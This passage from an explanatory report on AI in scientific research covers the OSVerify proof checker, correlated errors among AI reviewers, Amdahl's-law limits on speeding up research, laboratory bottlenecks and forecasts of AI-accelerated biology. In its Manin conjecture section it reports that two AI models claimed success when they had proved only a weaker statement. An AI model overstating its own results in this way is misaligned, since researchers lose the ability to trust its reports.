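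2. A validator examines one suspected error at a time, with the full proof available, and classifies it as unreal, minor or serious. It does this repeatedly, and OSVerify rejects the proof if enough of these verdicts call any one error serious.

Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on three collections of proofs whose validity experts or official solutions had already established. Putnam100 comes from an American university competition, Hard2Verify contains AI-written solutions to difficult problems, and FirstProof-Eval is based on First Proof's research problems. They deliberately used fairly weak models to imitate a reviewer who finds the problems too hard. The table shows the share of invalid proofs that one of these models, gpt-oss-120b, rejected while wrongly rejecting no more than 5 per cent of the valid ones.

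| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole proof | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 verdicts | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

A zero means that the method could stay within the limit on rejecting valid proofs only by accepting every proof. On average, experts would have to read 46 per cent fewer invalid proofs with OSVerify than with voting, or 57 per cent fewer with the trained validator. These collections are small. FirstProof-Eval, for example, has only 35 valid proofs, so OSVerify can reject just one of them within the 5 per cent limit.

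Nie and colleagues then used OSVerify with stronger models to review eleven OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in its field. It found a significant mistake in every one. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed they were real. All the main conclusions held after correction. The exercise did not measure how many other mistakes OSVerify missed.

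It also found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which says that a number attached to certain elliptic curves is always 1 or −1. These curves are important in number theory, and the conjecture had been open for more than 50 years. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026), in *On The Manin Constant*, describe how they proved it with AI. Nie, who had never studied number theory, first asked two AI models to solve it. Both models reported success, but the three authors discovered that the models had proved only a weaker statement. Further prompting produced a full proof, and Chi had AI models check the draft twelve times, and it passed every time.

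OSVerify then found a false claim that affected three places in the draft, and suggested a correction. It ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the GPT-6 Astra used in some of the twelve checks. This suggests how a reviewer searches can matter more than which model it uses, though one case is weak evidence.

The mistake in the Manin proof was easy to repair, but some mistakes are not. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a manuscript on another conjecture that had passed three AI reviews before OSVerify found an error that broke the proof. Liu helped to create OSVerify and is also an author of the Manin paper, so these examples come from someone with an interest in its success. An independent comparison on new papers that also counted false alarms would be stronger evidence.

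### When reviewers share the same blind spots

Twelve checks are much safer than one only if the reviewers make different mistakes. If each reviewer had independently had a one in four chance of noticing the error in the Manin proof, all twelve would have missed it only about 3 per cent of the time. But the reviewers came from just two models, and copies of a model tend to make correlated errors, meaning that they overlook the same things.

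Suppose a reviewer recognises 60 per cent of wrong proofs. If the reviewer has the same chance of recognising each one, and each verdict is independent, a majority vote of 101 verdicts will reject about 98 per cent of wrong proofs. But if the reviewer always recognises the same 60 per cent and never recognises the rest, a majority vote of 101 verdicts will still reject only 60 per cent.

Real models fall in between. When Nie and colleagues collected up to 64 verdicts from one model on each proof, most of the improvement came within the first few dozen. With each method using about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per proof, and the same 5 per cent limit, voting rejected 41 per cent of the invalid proofs in Putnam100 and OSVerify rejected 86 per cent. The same model could therefore detect many of the errors it had missed when voting, once something pointed it to them.

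Using different models helps less than one might expect, because they often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

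If an author uses an AI model to write or check a paper and a reviewer uses a similar model to generate the review, the review may repeat the author's oversight and make the paper look more thoroughly checked than it is. Jayaram and colleagues cite an analysis by Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, that classed 21 per cent of the reviews for a major AI conference in 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Ma adds that better AI reviewers won't fully solve the problem of unreliable papers, because careless authors can keep using worse tools.

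Letting reviewers talk to each other can also make their judgements worse. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, adding more AI judges did not significantly improve a group's accuracy. When the judges in a group were all alike, those in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than those in an incorrect minority. In more varied groups, the opposite happened.

To test AI help, Leike recommends adding deliberate flaws to a piece of work and seeing whether reviewers find them. This can reveal blind spots, including ones that two reviewers share, even if nobody knows whether the original work was correct. But people can only plant flaws they have thought of, and Wentworth is concerned about the flaws they haven't. An experiment may expose a flaw that no reviewer considered if the work makes a prediction, but conceptual safety research often makes none that anyone can safely test.

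## How much faster can experiments be made?

If AI instantly did everything in a laboratory project except the experiments, the project might finish about twice as fast. To speed it up much more, scientists would have to change the experiments themselves, by waiting less for equipment, repeating fewer failed runs and choosing more informative tests. Some laboratories have started to do this with robots and AI. But nobody knows how to speed up a human cell that divides once a day, or a disease that takes years to develop.

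### A backlog of untested ideas

In 2026, researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had changed their work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports an average saving of nearly seven hours a week, most of which the scientists put back into research. The average covers only those who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). About 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection, and 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

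People who save time by using AI spend some of it checking the output. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89 per cent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking. For 46 per cent, it is more than a quarter, or over an hour and three quarters for someone who saves seven hours. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that the share was highest in health and the life sciences. In those fields, checking an AI's output can mean running the experiment.

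The survey has several weaknesses. It recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The scientists also estimated how much time they saved, and the programmers in METR's study were badly wrong about their own time savings. A backlog can grow because AI supplies more ideas, even if laboratories run as many tests as before. The survey did not assess whether those ideas were any good, though Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. Only about a quarter of respondents named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

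Records of scientists' AI use, which don't rely on their memories, show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) classified about 207,000 research sessions. Gathering data takes 28.6 per cent of research time but accounted for only 11.5 per cent of sessions with the ordinary version of Claude, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). Analysing data takes 27.6 per cent of research time but accounted for 33.7 per cent of sessions. Scientists hardly used Claude for the 20 per cent of tasks that Anthropic rated least suitable for AI, which included most physical work.

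The AI model that classified the sessions identified the exact task only 69 per cent of the time in a test on artificial transcripts. But the broad pattern hardly changed when Anthropic kept only the sessions the model was confident about. OpenAI's users also work mostly with text. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that, among 1,819 academic scientists, reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages.

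### The limit on speed

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which 60 go on experiments and 40 on everything else, such as reading, planning, analysis and writing. If AI makes everything else instant, the project takes 60 weeks and runs 1.7 times faster. If the experiments also take half as long, it takes 30 weeks and runs 3.3 times faster. In general,

speed-up = 1 / [f/s + (1 − f)/a]

where f is the share of time spent on experiments, s is how many times faster the experiments become, and a is how many times faster everything else becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about parallel computers in 1967. The table shows the speed-up when everything else is instant.

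| Share of time spent on experiments | Experiments unchanged | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

AI could deliver most of the benefit without being instant. If it made the other 40 weeks of work ten times faster, the project would take 64 weeks. Making that work instant would save only four more. A more capable AI would then help mainly by improving the experiments.

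The formula adds up the time for each activity, which overstates the gain if the activities already overlap. A biologist who analyses last week's data while this week's cells are growing won't finish the project sooner by analysing the data faster. But the biologist could use the time saved to start a second project, so a laboratory's total output can grow by more than the speed of any one project.

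Anthropic used an economic model to estimate how much research output would rise if AI took over all non-physical research work and budgets stayed the same. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that output would rise 15 to 16 times in some computational fields. It would rise three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical work takes about 40 per cent of researchers' time. This second estimate is higher than the 2.5 in the table, but the table shows how soon one project finishes, whereas Anthropic's model estimates how much research a fixed budget buys.

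If the AI available now were widely adopted, the model's estimated speedups would be 2.02 times for statistics, 1.96 for computing and 1.41 for chemistry. These are scenarios, not measured gains, and they do not fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or the quality of the hypotheses.

### Which delays can laboratories shorten?

The 60 weeks of experiments in the example would include a lot of time when no experiment was running. The breakdown below is invented, but it shows what halving the total might involve.

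| Activity | Weeks now | Weeks after improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for equipment | 12 | 3 |
| Preparing samples | 8 | 2 |
| Repeating failed runs | 10 | 2.5 |
| Running tests that reveal little | 10 | 2.5 |
| Waiting for cells to grow and react | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 30 |

The laboratory has to cut the first four delays by three quarters to halve the total. Even if it eliminated them, and AI made all the other work instant, the project would still take 20 weeks.

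Waiting for equipment could get worse before it gets better. Google DeepMind points out that many scientists already struggle to get enough time in the facilities they need, and a small rise in demand can lengthen a queue a great deal. In a standard model of a single machine, with requests arriving at random and jobs of varying length, the average wait is

wait = average job length × u / (1 − u)

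where u is the share of time the machine is in use. At 80 per cent, people wait for four times the length of an average job. At 95 per cent, they wait for 19 times. So if AI's suggestions led scientists to request 19 per cent more tests on a machine that was 80 per cent busy, the average wait would rise almost fivefold. More machines would shorten the queue again, and so would opening existing ones to outsiders. Google DeepMind suggests that public research bodies rent out bench space and equipment time to people testing computer predictions.

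Robots can do much of the preparation. They can also reduce failed runs by measuring and mixing the same way every time, but when a run does fail, someone has to work out why. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of this kind of skill, which gives AI agents raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks because everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

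Some waiting is part of the experiment. Human cells in a dish often take about a day to divide, so growing a thousand times as many takes ten doublings, or around ten days, however many robots the lab has. An ordinary laboratory mouse lives for two to three years, so a study of whether a drug extends its life takes about that long. To learn whether a treatment prevents deaths over five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years.

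Researchers can sometimes avoid these waits by measuring something that changes sooner. In the 1990s, researchers testing HIV drugs began measuring the amount of virus in patients' blood, which changes within weeks, instead of counting illnesses and deaths. An accurate enough simulation can also replace some tests, although the seven cell models described earlier did worse than simple addition.

Enrolling more people can also bring an answer sooner. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial of their Covid vaccine included about 43,000 people and recorded 170 cases in less than four months, 162 of them among those given a placebo. With a tenth as many people, it would probably have recorded about 17 cases in that time. But even a larger trial could not have shown in four months whether the vaccine still worked after a year.

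### Choosing tests and running them together

A hundred one-week tests take a week if a laboratory can run them all at once, and almost two years if each depends on the result of the last. Most research falls in between, with rounds of simultaneous tests and a pause after each round to decide what to try next. Buying more equipment allows more tests in a round but doesn't reduce the number of rounds. Reducing that number requires learning more from each round.

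Suppose exactly one of 64 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and a one-week test shows whether a sample contains it. The information a test is expected to provide, measured in bits, is

I = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of a positive result. Testing one compound alone has a 1 in 64 chance of a positive result and provides about 0.12 bits on average. Testing a mixture of 32 compounds has an even chance and provides 1 bit, the most that any yes-or-no test can. Whatever the result, 32 compounds remain, and the scientist can split those in half for the next test. Finding one compound among 64 takes 6 bits, so six tests are enough. Testing compounds one after another would take about 32 tests on average.

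Six tests in sequence would take six weeks, though, while testing all 64 compounds separately but simultaneously would take only one. The scientist can get the answer in one week with six tests by numbering the compounds from 0 to 63 in six-digit binary and testing six mixtures at the same time. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. Compound 37 is 100101 in binary, so if it is the active one, only the first, fourth and sixth mixtures kill the bacterium.

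This works because only one compound is active, mixing doesn't change its effect and the tests are always accurate. Real experiments rarely meet all these conditions, so laboratories have to repeat tests or mix fewer compounds at a time.

In 2004, Ross King and colleagues measured the benefit of choosing experiments well, using a robot that worked out what certain yeast genes do. A program chose experiments by weighing their cost against how many hypotheses they were likely to eliminate. This cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. But the program performed only about as well as people choosing experiments for the same task, so these figures do not show how much a good scientist would gain from using it.

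Better candidates also reduce the number of tests needed. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reports that between 22 and 35 per cent of Claude's protein designs bound to their targets, so each success took three to five tests on average.

A laboratory can raise its hit rate by testing only safe ideas, so a high hit rate is not always a good aim. Suppose one idea takes a week to test, has a 50 per cent chance of success and would be worth 1 unit if it succeeded. Another takes four weeks, has a 5 per cent chance and would be worth 100 units. On average, the first is worth 0.5 units per week of testing and the second 1.25, even though the second will almost certainly fail. About half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said AI had encouraged them towards safer projects. Codreanu told Gamble that AI could help to rank hypotheses by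 feasibility, novelty and expected value, but someone still has to decide how much each matters.

### What have automated laboratories achieved?

An automated laboratory connects robots to software that chooses the next experiment. In 2020, for example, a robot at the University of Liverpool moved around an ordinary laboratory for eight days and ran 688 experiments. It found a mixture six times better than the initial ones at using light to produce hydrogen from water.

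OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a larger project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins using the contents of broken-open cells, so nobody has to grow living cells for each test. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, Ginkgo's robots tried them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and reduced the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent.

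Most of the speed came from running many tests at the same time. If each of the 36,000 mixtures had depended on the result of the previous one and taken an hour, the project would have lasted more than four years. The project suited automation unusually well because the reactions were small and quick, and a machine could measure the protein they produced.

The 40 per cent figure measures the reduction in the protein's cost, not how much faster the research went or how much GPT-5 contributed. To measure GPT-5's contribution, someone would have to compare it with scientists who had the same robots and the same number of tests. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, has spent months planning a contest between a leading scientist and OpenAI's latest models, according to The Information's *Inside the Drama Behind a Biology Contest*. The contest could provide this comparison if the conditions were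 equal.

Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory at Berkeley, now runs experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. But a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty ingredient container can stop it overnight. The system then alerts a graduate student, who can check the cameras and try to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the scientists had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

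A laboratory that ran at 100 times human speed would still be 50 times faster than a person if these stoppages left it idle half the time. Interpreting the results is a more serious limit. If robots make 100 samples a day and chemists can properly examine only five, the laboratory produces five reliable results a day and 95 doubtful ones. The A-Lab needed 17 days for the experiments in its disputed 2023 paper, but *Nature* corrected the paper about two years later.

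James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive and can carry out only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate. The range may widen, as companies and governments are investing in the field. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) reports on a visit to a Ginkgo laboratory where robots have replaced the benches. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of automated facilities. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still describes experimental testing as expensive and time-consuming.

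### Could decades of biology happen in a few years?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic forecast in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He predicted that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, "powerful AI" could bring the progress biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years. By "powerful AI" he means systems more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies.

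The forecast amounts to a tenfold speed-up. In the example above, that would mean finishing the 100-week project in ten weeks, so the experiments would have to run six times faster even if everything else were instant. That is impossible if growing the cells takes 20 weeks.

Amodei accepts that experiments take time and that scientists have to repeat some of them in sequence, but he thinks much other work can happen in parallel. He also argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most of the progress in biology, and he gives CRISPR as an example. Biologists took 25 years to get from discovering its repeats to making a gene-editing tool, but they did not spend most of that time waiting for cells to grow. If more and better researchers would have seen the possibility sooner, AI could save years without speeding up any experiment.

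Clinical trials are harder to speed up. Amodei argues that they take so long largely because most drugs work only slightly, and that AI would find drugs with larger effects. He is partly right, because a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large, which makes recruitment much quicker. But a larger effect doesn't shorten the time each patient has to take the drug before the benefits and harms appear.

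The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from adopting them, and argue that the last two are limited by how fast people and institutions change. They expect the largest effects to take decades, as electricity's did because factories had to be redesigned to use it. In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), they compare producing papers faster to adding lanes to a road when the delay is at a toll booth. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they say that AI will be transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities.

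Part of the disagreement is about which stage to measure. A treatment can be approved five years after it is discovered and take another ten to reach most patients. Amodei's forecast is mainly about discovering and developing treatments, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is mainly about when people's lives change. Surveys of scientists don't help much in choosing between the two forecasts. Liao and colleagues found that 98 per cent of their respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, which is compatible with either.

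The two views do seem to imply different values for some things that people can measure:

| Quantity | If AI speeds up biology tenfold | If testing and adoption set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds of experiments for each confirmed discovery | Falls sharply | Falls slightly |
| Share of drugs that pass phase 2 trials | Rises far above the past rate of 29% | Stays fairly close to 29% |
| Time from choosing a drug's target to approval, often over ten years | Falls to a few years for many drugs | Stays near ten years for most |
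| Time from approval to use by most suitable patients | May fall or stay the same | Remains several years |

A higher phase 2 success rate could raise output even if trials took just as long as before. At the approval rate of the 2010s, companies had to start trials of around 12 drugs for each one approved. If the phase 2 rate doubled to 58 per cent and the other rates stayed the same, they would need only about six, so the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs. Even if every drug passed phase 2, output would rise only about 3.4 times. The rest of Amodei's tenfold acceleration would have to come from faster trials, more of them, or drugs that do much more good.
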